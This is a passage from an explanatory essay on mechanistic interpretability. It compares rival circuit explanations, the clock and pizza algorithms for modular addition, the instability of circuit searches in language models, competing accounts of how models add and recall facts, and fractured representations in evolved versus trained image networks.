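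When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

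### Whether uniqueness matters

One reply is that an explanation only has to be useful. If it lets someone predict and control the network's behavior, a second explanation that does the same doesn't undermine it. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations assume different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results.

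This seems right for some of the rival explanations. Two mappings that put "at least one" in different neurons can both be true, because a network can store a value twice, as the copying network does with its input. But it isn't right for the two XOR programs, because the choice between them affects how someone should try to change the network. Suppose they want it to answer 1 only when B alone is 1. Under the second program, they can do that by fixing "A but not B" at 0, but the first program has no such value.

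The other reply is to make the criteria stricter. Preferring the smallest circuit did not narrow the candidates to one in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation. They find it more promising to require that an explanation account for every part of the network, including the parts outside the circuit. That would help with the 85 circuits, because deleting everything else shows only that a circuit can compute XOR by itself, not that the network normally relies on it. A network with a spare copy of its mechanism would contain several such circuits. They also suggest combining several kinds of test, but they did not measure how many explanations would survive either proposal.

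### Two ways to add on a clock face

Researchers wrote the two XOR programs by hand, but networks trained on modular addition seem to have learned different programs for the same task. Addition modulo 12 works like a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1. Both known methods place each number n on a circle at an angle of wn, with coordinates (cos wn, sin wn). On a clock face, w is 30°. Networks can also use multiples of this angle, called higher frequencies.

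Neel Nanda and colleagues described the first method, now called the clock, in 2023. It multiplies cosines and sines of the two inputs to get the angle of their sum:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb$$

The network then gives every candidate answer c a score and chooses the highest. It multiplies the first result by cos wc and the second by sin wc, and adds them:

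$$\text{clock score} = \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The score is 1 when c is the right answer. For 3 + 5, the answer 8 scores 1, while 7 and 9 score cos 30° = 0.87.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a second method in networks with a similar design. It averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint is

$$\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

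For 3 + 5, the points are at 90° and 150°, so the midpoint is at 120°. Doubling that angle gives 240°, the position of 8. The midpoint lies inside the circle, in one of the slices that give the pizza method its name. Its distance from the centre depends on how far apart the inputs are.

Sometimes the midpoint is on the opposite side of the centre from the half-angle in the formula. For 10 + 3, the half-angle is 195° and the midpoint is at 15°. The answer is the same, because doubling either angle gives 30° modulo 360°, the position of 1.

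To double an angle t, the network can use absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The difference |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. At 120° it is −0.37 instead of −0.50, and trained networks use more complicated combinations. Apart from this approximation, the result is

$$\text{pizza score} = \big|\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\big|\,\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

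The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the clock score. When the inputs are six apart on a 12-hour clock, such as 1 and 7, their points are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The first factor is then 0, so every candidate scores 0 and the method cannot pick an answer.

Other frequencies don't rescue the pizza with modulus 12. An odd frequency also gives 0 for opposite inputs, and an even one gives c and c + 6 the same score. But Zhong and colleagues noticed that the pizzas in their networks came with companions, which average the inputs on a circle of twice the frequency and reverse the sign. A companion's score works out as −cos(w(a−b))·cos(w(a+b−c)), which is at its strongest in favour of the right answer when the inputs are opposite. If we add half of this to the pizza score, the method gets all 144 pairs right. These are the scores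 for the right answer, 8:

| Sum | Clock | Pizza alone | Pizza with half its companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

The clock gives the same answer as the pizza with its companion for every pair of inputs. The two are therefore extensionally equal if "output" means the final answer, but not if it means the twelve scores. Anyone who can see the scores can tell them apart without looking inside the network, so anyone making a claim about outputs has to specify whether it covers the scores or only the answer.

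Zhong and colleagues trained their networks on addition modulo 59, where no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle. Their networks also combine several circles, so inputs that are nearly opposite on one are closer together on another. In one pizza network, accuracy was 32.8% with a single circle and 91.4% with three. The companions were also visible in that network but had little effect on its final answers.

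They used several tests to tell the methods apart. They compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was constant, so that it could combine the two inputs only by adding them. Both networks were fully accurate. The tests included:

- **Dependence on the difference.** They grouped the inputs by a − b and compared how much the right answer's score varied within groups with how much it varied overall. A ratio near 0 suggests a pizza. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with standard attention.
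- **Symmetry.** Averaging treats the two inputs alike, so small changes to either point should affect the scores in the same way. Multiplying generally doesn't have this property. The similarity of the effects was 99% with constant attention and 33% with standard attention.
- **Fit of the formulas.** When the researchers kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores. The clock formula accounted for about 75%.

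Testing only one explanation can mislead. A researcher who hadn't thought of the pizza might have accepted the clock at 75% and attributed the remaining quarter to noise. The pizza isn't the only alternative, since only about a third of the accurate one-layer networks arranged their numbers in circles.

The evidence for the pizza algorithm also has a gap. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues verified the angle-doubling step by listing the MLP component's outputs for all possible inputs. Even within this single step, confirming the outputs leaves open how the neurons produce them.

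### One algorithm after all?

Two papers from 2025 argue that the clock and the pizza are not separate algorithms, for different reasons.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe a more general program that covers both. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which finds a number from its remainders. For example, the numbers below 91 that leave remainder 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that leave remainder 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists, so the two remainders are enough to identify it.

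Each frequency gives high scores to a set of candidates around the right answer, in its own ordering of the numbers. The scores from different frequencies add up, and the right answer is the one that scores high at all of them. The paper calls this the approximate Chinese remainder theorem, "approximate" because the sets need not divide the numbers into exact remainder classes. It proves that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and reports that trained networks of several designs follow this pattern. McCracken and colleagues compare the clock and the pizza to two versions of the same search program that store their data in different structures.

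Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the supposed clock networks also average their inputs. The combined input to a typical first-layer neuron, before ReLU, is close to

$$\cos(wa + \varphi) + \cos(wb + \varphi'),$$

where φ and φ′ are fixed shifts. If the two shifts are equal, the sum depends only on the midpoint of the two points on the circle, which is the pizza's first step. If they differ from neuron to neuron, the group of neurons keeps the positions of a and b separately. The paper proves that, under certain symmetry conditions on the shifts, these are the only two possibilities, so the clock's representation can't occur in that layer.

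To check the conditions, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained hundreds of networks. The shifts were nearly always close to equal in those with standard attention and in those with constant attention. They also downloaded the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In each, the activations for one frequency formed a flat disc, as midpoints would, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. The clock network's neurons also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of a pizza network.

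The earlier measurements can still be correct, because the 0.85 comes from the final scores and the disc is in the first layer after attention. A network that starts with midpoints need not end with scores that depend strongly on the difference. In the table above, adding half the companion already narrows the range from 0–1 to 0.50–0.75.

The two arguments support different conclusions. McCracken and colleagues chose a coarser program, which a network could carry out by multiplying or by averaging. It is probably a safe description of both kinds of network, but it can't settle which operation a particular network uses. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make a factual claim about the operation, so a network that multiplied in its first layer would be a counterexample. Their evidence is strong for the designs they tested, and it casts doubt on the clock as an account of the first layer. They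 also tested a design that joins the two inputs end to end instead of adding them. Although this design keeps the two positions separate, they group it with the others because the disc is a flattened version of its shape. This grouping is another choice about how much detail a program should include.

Similar disagreements arose over other groups, as McCracken and colleagues recount. In mathematics, a group is a set with a way of combining any two members, subject to a few rules. Examples include the numbers 0 to 11 under addition modulo 12 and the reorderings of a list, combined by carrying out one after another. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues concluded in 2023 that networks represent each member as a matrix and multiply the matrices, which extends the clock to all groups. Dashiell Stander and colleagues then studied networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions and found circuits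 based on cosets instead. Cosets divide a group into blocks of equal size. In addition modulo 6, for example, {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5} are cosets, each containing the numbers with the same remainder modulo 3.

McCracken and colleagues agree with the coset account and conjecture that approximate cosets will appear in networks trained on any group. They have tested this only on modular addition and rely on Stander and colleagues' work for reorderings, so the conjecture remains open for many other groups.

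### Unstable circuits in language models

Nobody can list every program that a language model might be running, so researchers look for alternatives indirectly. They repeat a circuit search with different examples or methods to check whether the result changes, and it usually does.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, explain why a circuit search can give unstable results. A typical search gives each connection a score, which measures how much the output changes when the connection carries the value it would have on an altered prompt. Each score is specific to one prompt and one alteration, and scores vary widely between prompts. The search averages the scores, often using a fast approximation that adds error, and then applies a cutoff. Small changes in the averages can therefore move many connections in or out of the circuit. The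 researchers resampled the examples, paraphrased the prompts and varied the settings on three models, and almost every kind of change produced substantially different circuits.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much this affects the conclusions. The study was motivated by European law, which requires documentation of how high-risk AI systems work; two auditors with the same model should file compatible accounts. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, on GPT-2 and the task of deciding whether John gave the drink to Mary. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers perform the computation and how widely it is spread.

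Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a statement, and two randomly chosen statements disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement was that the computation happens in the early layers, and the second most common was that it happens in the late layers. Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only the layers they pointed to, the disagreement rate fell to 27.1%. Random circuits of matching size disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the searches do better than chance, but their conclusions still depend heavily on the settings.

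However, different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a copying task. The input contains a sequence such as "A B C D" and later "A B C", and the model has to produce "D". They sorted the symbols into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a mixed control. Three searches for each model and condition produced 75 circuits.

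The circuits for rare and common symbols looked different, and those for rare symbols were larger. But connections found only with symbols from one frequency band also helped on the other bands. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations from one band could replace those from another. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search returns one of many interchangeable circuits, and call the apparent difference "phantom specialization".

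Such a result could also come from tests too weak to detect a difference. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules and a cue that indicated which to use. In six of these networks, disabling components confirmed that the rules relied on different parts, and the same tests detected the difference. The researchers warn that their tests can't rule out specialisation at particular positions in the text or within a component.

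The result of testing a circuit also depends on which connections researchers keep. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those that the search rejected. This raised accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections, so a circuit could pass largely because of connections that were supposedly outside it.

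Mahale argues that the GPT-2 circuits are not interchangeable in this way. Pairs of circuits agreed on about 60% of examples, but we would expect almost all of that agreement even if their successes were unrelated. This is weaker evidence for different mechanisms than it seems, because many of the circuits were hardly doing the task. About a third of the 7,561 circuits had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and the smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time. The largest were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of examples. For those, the lack of correlation mainly means that their few mistakes fell on different examples. Mahale's results show that a search can return circuits that fail at the task, and a researcher should discard those before asking whether the rest are competing explanations.

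A stable circuit can still be uninformative. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models. For each task, they built one circuit from the parts that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. They then compared how much performance on the task fell when they disabled that circuit with how much it fell when they disabled the other tasks' circuits.

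| Parts in the circuit | Share of a typical example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit | Extra accuracy lost from disabling the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Whole components | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

These figures come from one search method, but a second method gave a similar contrast. Circuits made of whole components hardly changed from example to example, but disabling the "addition circuit" typically hurt addition no more than disabling another task's circuit did. In one Llama model, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks, which probably do general processing that every task needs. Circuits made of neurons were specific to their tasks but varied so much between examples that they hardly described the task as a whole.

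The choice of method affected which circuit was found more than the choice of task did. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Circuits found by two methods on the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits found by one method on two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. A researcher who compared circuits from different methods could easily mistake a difference between the methods for a difference between mechanisms.

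*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) removes some of this instability by running a search many times on random subsets of the examples and keeping only the parts that nearly always appear. Suppose each run drops each example with probability 0.9, and a neuron appears in more than 90% of the runs. If someone changes four examples, all four are absent from 0.9⁴ = 66% of the runs, so the change can affect at most 34% of the runs, and the neuron still appears in more than half. On GPT-2, the resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer connections and were at least as accurate. But the guarantee covers only changes to the examples, so a different search method could produce another circuit that is just as stable.

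### A checklist for comparing rivals

1. Specify each rival as fully as the favoured explanation, and include a lookup table among the rivals.
2. State whether the output is the chosen answer or the full set of scores. If the rivals predict different scores, compare those first.
3. Merge rivals that differ only in wording, such as two formulas that exchange 0 and 1. If you count them separately, say why the difference matters.
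4. Exclude any rival that has to distinguish two inputs in a layer where their activations are the same.
5. Find a swap or a new input for which the rivals predict different answers, and write down the predictions before running it. Allow every rival the same kind of map and the same amount of searching.
6. Check that each circuit does the task when it keeps only its own connections. Then test it on the examples used to find the other circuits, and disable it to see whether unrelated tasks suffer as much.
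7. Repeat the search with other examples, methods and settings that a competent researcher could defend, and compare circuits of similar size. Mahale suggests accepting a conclusion only if it reaches a share of the results fixed in advance, such as 80%.
8. Run the same comparison on networks that are known to use different methods. If it finds no difference there, it can't support a claim that two mechanisms are the same.
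9. If several rivals survive, report only what they have in common. For a modular addition network, that might be "it places the numbers on circles and combines several frequencies", with no claim about whether it multiplies or averages.

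## Checking whether one mechanism serves all the inputs

To test whether a network uses one mechanism for all the inputs, a researcher finds the parts that produce the answers on some inputs and checks whether the same parts produce them on the others. The researcher then removes those parts, usually by setting their activations to zero or to an average value, and records which answers go wrong.

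Where the errors fall matters as much as how many there are. Suppose removing a group of neurons causes errors on half of the 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99. If the group is one of the two column adders described earlier, the errors are either all the sums whose first number is below 50 or all those whose first number is 50 or more. If the group belongs to a single adder, the errors may be spread over all the numbers. Accuracy is 50% either way, so to tell these cases apart, the researcher should plot the errors on a grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other.

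A single mechanism can produce a patch of errors. A child who knows column addition but has forgotten 7 + 8 will get 396 of the 10,000 sums wrong, those with a 7 and an 8 in the units column or the tens column. We can tell that the child has one method with one missing fact because forgetting that fact causes errors in both columns, much as Evans argued that losing one name should spoil ten sentences.

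Removing a component can also do too much damage or too little. Some components do general processing, so removing them harms addition along with everything else, as Li and Subramani found for many components in their task circuits. Other components contribute to an answer without deciding it. Suppose three neurons add 4, 3 and 2 points to the right answer's score, and the best wrong answer has 6 points. Removing the neuron that adds 2 leaves 7 points, so the network still answers correctly and the neuron looks useless. A researcher who records the scores as well as the answers will see its contribution.

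### Addition by many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, ran removal tests on four language models, including Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, using short calculations such as "226 − 68 =" as prompts. Llama 3 8B still got most of these right when only about 200 neurons were kept in each middle or late layer, roughly 1.5% of that layer's neurons.

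Nikankin and colleagues plotted each important neuron's activation against the two numbers in the calculation. One neuron was active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to a property of one of the two numbers, such as whether it is even. The researchers call these rules heuristics, and their automatic classifier matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of heuristic.

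They then removed all the neurons of one type at a time. For each type, they tested 100 calculations that the rule covers and 100 that it doesn't. Average accuracy on the covered calculations fell by 29 points from 95%, so the model still got most of them right. Accuracy on the others usually fell less. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons why most of the covered calculations survived. Some neurons don't respond to inputs that their rule covers, and several rules contribute to each calculation. When they instead removed neurons from all the rules that apply to a given calculation, accuracy fell much further. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought it close to zero.

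They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. One of their results fits this account poorly, because Llama's wrong calculations had more heuristic neurons associated with them than its correct ones. Coverage by the rules therefore doesn't predict success. The neurons' combined push towards the right answer was only slightly weaker when Llama got the calculation wrong. The researchers also chose the types of rule by looking at the plots, and they acknowledge that this imposes human categories on the network.

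### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a very different conclusion about some of the same models. They found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent a number a by its position on a line and on four circles:

$$B(a) = \big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\big]\quad\text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

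T is the period, which is how far you count before returning to the same point on the circle. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they call the whole arrangement a generalised helix.

The circles and the line give 57 + 68 without any step that computes a carry. On the circle with period 10, each step is 36°, so 57 is at 252° and 68 is at 288°. These angles add up to 540°, or 180° after a full turn, which is the position of 5, the last digit of the answer. On the circle with period 100, each step is 3.6°, and the angles 205.2° and 244.8° add up to 450°, or 90°, the position of 25. The line gives a rough size, which is enough to choose 125 over 25.

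According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, attention in GPT-J copies the helices for the two numbers, a and b, to the last position in the text, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The MLP components in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. To test the representation, they ran the model with a different first number and inserted the fitted helix for the original one. At the best layer, this raised the original answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's real activations and 3.09 when they inserted a fitted polynomial with as many terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

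Removing the helix from a number's activations did about as much harm as removing those activations entirely. But such broad damage is weak evidence for a single adder. Any method of adding has to read the two numbers, so a set of small rules would also fail without the representation they all read.

Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the operation that combines the two helices. They suspect the model multiplies sines and cosines, as in the clock account of modular addition. They also warn that rotation could be one of several methods in use, and they found weaker evidence for rotation in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

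### Which findings conflict

Different models can't explain the disagreement, because both studies include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Part of the answer is that they describe different levels. Let s = a + b, and imagine a neuron with the activation

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(36^\circ (s-5)) - 0.9\big).$$

This neuron is active only when s ends in 5, because the cosine is 1 there and at most 0.81 for any other last digit. Its activation looks like a narrow rule about sums ending in 5 when plotted, and like a readout of the circle with period 10 when fitted with waves. Ten such neurons, one for each last digit, could read out the whole circle. Removing one would cause errors on only the 1,000 sums with that last digit, so one rotation mechanism can produce the patchy damage that Nikankin and colleagues found.

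It is still disputed whether the neurons read a shared value for a + b or each applies its own rule to a and b. Replacing the circle position for 5 with the position for 7 could help decide. If all ten neurons read the same circle, the answer's last digit should change to 7, whatever the two numbers were. In the closest experiment so far, Kantamneni and Tegmark wrote a fitted helix for a + b into the last position of GPT-J. With only nine terms, the helix restored the right answer at some layers better than a general-purpose, 27-dimensional summary of the activations did. This favours a shared value. But the result is an average over 100 pairs of prompts that the model could already solve, and GPT-J gets 19.5% of the 10,000 sums wrong, so it can't show whether the same mechanism handles them all.

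Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. For 36 + 59, they found one path that estimates the size of the answer and another that computes its last digit. The second path includes a feature (a pattern of activations) for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, and this feature favours answers ending in 5. They found such features active in unrelated text as well as in written sums.

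These two paths fit the findings of *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, an earlier study of a GPT-2 model trained further on arithmetic. In that model, circles with long periods gave the approximate size of the answer, and circles with short periods gave properties such as whether it was odd or even. Both paths contribute to the same sum, so they count as one mechanism here. The feature for 6 and 9 is more like the child's fact about 7 + 8, because it applies to few sums but is part of a method that handles all of them.

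The numbers in these experiments were short enough for each model to read as a single piece of text. Models that read one digit at a time need some way to combine the columns. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) trained probes on models adding three long numbers and recovered both the carry into a column and the column's own digit sum. This doesn't show that the models use the carry. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) argues that because the carry is essential to addition, the lack of evidence for its causal role casts doubt on the circuits found so far. The argument seems fair for long numbers, but it goes too far for two-digit sums, because the rotation for 57 + 68 reaches 25 without a carry.

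Errors alone can also give evidence about mechanisms in models whose internals outsiders can't inspect. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that every leading model it tested did poorly on long sums. In most errors, the model either misaligned the two numbers or got a borderline carry wrong, for example by carrying when the digits add up to 9. Together these made up 87.9% of the errors for Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% for GPT-5 and 92.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The carry errors were largely consistent with each borderline carry failing independently with the same probability p. A sum with n borderline carries would then be correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 82% when p = 2% and n = 10. We would expect this equal risk if the model used one slightly unreliable procedure for every borderline carry, but several equally unreliable procedures would produce the same pattern.

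*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that Gemini Pro probably doesn't use one mechanism for all inputs. As the input numbers got longer, the accuracy of Gemini Flash and DeepSeek fell along a predicted curve, but Pro's accuracy was erratic. The paper suggests that Pro chooses different algorithms for different lengths. When the prompt made the models work through the digits in a set way, all three followed the curve. That supports the suggestion, but the prompt also made the models write out every intermediate result, which might itself have made Pro's accuracy less erratic.

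### Recall in two steps

A language model asked for the birth year of the director of *Cape Fear* could first recall Martin Scorsese and then his birth year, 1942. The answer is g(f(x)), where x is the film, f finds a film's director and g finds a person's birth year. Or the model might have learned a direct link from the film to the year. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) searched for the intermediate value f(x) in tasks of this form.

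Their main tool was the logit lens, which treats the activations in a middle layer as if they came from the last layer and lists the words the model would then favour. If f(x) is at the top of the list it scores 1, in second place 1/2, in tenth place 1/10, and so on. Each example gets the highest score that an intermediate value reaches in any layer. (Some tasks allow another route. To add 100 and then double, a model could double first and then add 200, so they counted that intermediate value too.)

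In Llama 3 3B, two tasks gave very different results. One task asks for the opposite of an English word in Spanish, so "bogus" becomes "authentic" and then "auténtico". The English opposite appeared clearly in the middle layers before the Spanish answer did. The other task asks for the birth year of a film's director, and the lens found no sign of the director before the year appeared. Both patterns come from examples the model answered correctly, and nearly every example within each task behaved the same way.

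Across all the tasks, 82% of examples scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, but the form of a task didn't determine which. Scores for the task of adding 100 and then doubling were spread more evenly, so even a single task can mix the two patterns.

Across tasks, the presence of an intermediate value correlated only weakly with accuracy, with an r² of 0.22, meaning that a straight line accounts for 22% of the variation. It correlated much more strongly with the geometry of the model's word representations, with an r² of 0.65. A model has one list of numbers for each word it reads and another for each word it can output. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for one fixed shift that would turn the input's list into something close to the answer's list, and tested it on examples not used to find it. The better the shift worked, the weaker the trace of the intermediate value, f(x).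 Their explanation is that the model goes directly from x to the answer when its learned representations already make that easy.

The link with geometry had an average r² of 0.66 across the five models tested, but this fell to 0.30 with a different decoding method. For Llama 3 3B, only 12 tasks had enough correct answers to include. The measure of fit could also favour tasks where the output lists for different birth years are all similar, because a single shift will land close to all of them without picking out the right year.

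Knowing both steps was often not enough to put them together. Khandelwal and Pavlick took the examples for which a model could answer f and g separately and counted how often it failed on g(f(x)). For Llama 3 3B the failure rate was between 20% and 100%, depending on the task. These are the rates for other models on four of the tasks:

| Comparison | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, smallest (1B) and largest (405B) | 72% | 39% |
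| OLMo 2, smallest (1B) and largest (32B) | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

One possible reason for the gap is timing. A prompt that asks for Scorsese's birth year contains his name, so every layer can use it. If the prompt asks for the birth year of the director of *Cape Fear* instead, his name becomes available only partway through the network, if at all, which may be after the layers that look up birth years. Traces of f(x) seemed weaker overall in the failures, but Khandelwal and Pavlick attribute this mainly to the mix of tasks, because several tasks had strong traces even when the model failed.

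### When the middle step doesn't show up

The model may represent the director even when the logit lens doesn't detect him. The lens detects a value only if the model stores it in roughly the form it uses for output. Khandelwal and Pavlick also searched only for the first piece of each name or word. An English opposite is often a single piece, so their search often covered the whole word. For Scorsese, the lens would have to find "Martin", but the model might represent the man without yet preparing to write his first name.

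A second decoder, which feeds the activations into another run of the model and prompts it to repeat them as a word, gave broadly similar results. This makes a simple oversight less likely, but the information could still be stored in a form that both decoders miss. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about claims that models represent features as directions. Such a claim is well defined only for a stated model, location, feature definition and set of test data. The claim that the director is absent needs the same qualifications, plus the name of the decoder.

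A researcher could strengthen the case that the director is absent by asking the model for only the director and checking that the same decoder finds him in that case. They could also disable the parts that the model needs for naming directors. If the model still gave the right birth years, it would have to be finding them another way.

Finding a value in a model doesn't prove that the model uses it. To test this, Khandelwal and Pavlick took an activation from a run where the model gave the opposite of one word in German and wrote it into a run where the model gave the opposite of a second word in Spanish. The measure for the original Spanish answer fell by 0.95. The measure for the Spanish opposite of the first word rose by 0.20, which is some evidence that the activation carried the opposite and that the model used it. But the swap was much better at suppressing the old answer than at producing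 the new one, and in the arithmetic tasks the swap may only have carried over the other run's final answer.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Small networks that draw pictures avoid much of this difficulty, because a researcher can see what every neuron does on every input. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) uses networks that take a point's position as input and output its colour. Running such a network on every position draws one picture.

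One of their networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites from sets of 15. The software then made random changes to the networks that drew the chosen pictures. Over many rounds, visitors arrived at a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then gave a second network the same layers but random weights, and trained it by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error, until its skull looked identical to the first.

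Each neuron's activation at every position also makes a picture, so the researchers could compare the insides of the two networks. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons show the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The pictures from the trained network are a patchwork of fine, irregular detail, and the skull's symmetry appears in the output but in none of the 12 inner layers.

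They also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, changing one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorts the picture and breaks its symmetry.

Changing a weight can show whether one mechanism serves all the inputs. Suppose one network has a single neuron that computes |x|, while another sums the outputs of two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Both networks output 3 at x = 3 and at x = −3. If we double the weight on the first network's neuron, it outputs 6 at both inputs. If we double the weight on the second network's ReLU(x) neuron, the network outputs 6 at x = 3 but still 3 at x = −3, because that neuron outputs 0 for negative x.

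Kumar and colleagues propose that conventional training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". "Fractured" means that disconnected parts of a network handle a single concept, such as when it draws the two sides of a skull separately. "Entangled" means that features that should be independent affect one another, such as when a weight that changes an apple's size also changes its stem. They expect such networks to have trouble handling unfamiliar inputs, producing new variations and learning further.

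The trained network might still look tidy if its activations were rotated. Kumar and colleagues tried one standard rotation, and the network looked only slightly more organised. They also changed weights along random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of rotation, and the trained network's image of a skull still lost its shape. The evidence is mostly visual and covers three pictures (a skull, a butterfly and an apple). The researchers chose which examples to print, but they published all the others.

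### From the skull to large models

The comparison with language models is much less certain. Training a network on one skull does little to make it learn that skulls are symmetric, whereas a language model's training data includes addition in a huge number of contexts. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data might unify a fractured concept and newer architectures might already help.

Their evidence from language models is mostly about behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but always answered 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They take this as clear evidence that it added different objects in different ways. It could also have used one mechanism for addition and misread the numbers in the question about animals. GPT-4 doesn't make this mistake, but it may still use separate mechanisms, since the skull networks did so and gave perfect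 outputs.

Kumar and colleagues also cite the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found, but neurons that each respond to a narrow range of inputs can still belong to one rotation mechanism. Finding different circuits doesn't prove that there are different mechanisms either, since the circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found were largely interchangeable. Kumar and colleagues also suggest that neurons with several unrelated functions are a symptom of fracture and entanglement. Cammarata, and separately Shone and Dunlap, have since found that such neurons are much less common in language models than researchers had believed.

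Gradient descent doesn't always produce a patchwork. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) added a second network to compress the first one's activations. They trained the first network to be easy to compress as well as accurate. Some of the butterfly networks had far more regular and symmetric neurons than ordinary training produces. However, the results varied with the random starting weights, and the butterfly's body came out slightly worse.

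Sheppard and colleagues then trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, using half of the 9,312 possible problems. With a standard penalty on large weights, it typically took 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on the other half. Adding the best version of the compression method reduced this to 8,000. In some versions, a compressing network with fixed random weights also helped, so part of the gain may come from simplifying the activations in almost any way. They haven't yet tried the method on language models. Faster learning is only indirect evidence about mechanisms. Finding out whether the transformer uses the same parts for every division would require a removal test.

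## Checking whether the function can be moved, applied to new inputs and combined

A programmer who has defined double = λx. x + x can use it anywhere in a program without writing out the addition again. The reuse claim is that a network has something comparable. But reuse covers several abilities, and a network could have one without the others, so each needs its own experiment:

| What a programmer can do | Example | Matching experiment on a network |
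|---|---|---|
| Define a function once | double = λx. x + x | Specify a task in several ways and check whether the same activations result |
| Apply it to any suitable argument | double(3), double(50) | Copy the activations that seem to stand for the task into a run on a new input |
| Combine it with other functions | double(half(6)) = 6 | Combine the activations for two tasks and check whether the network does both |
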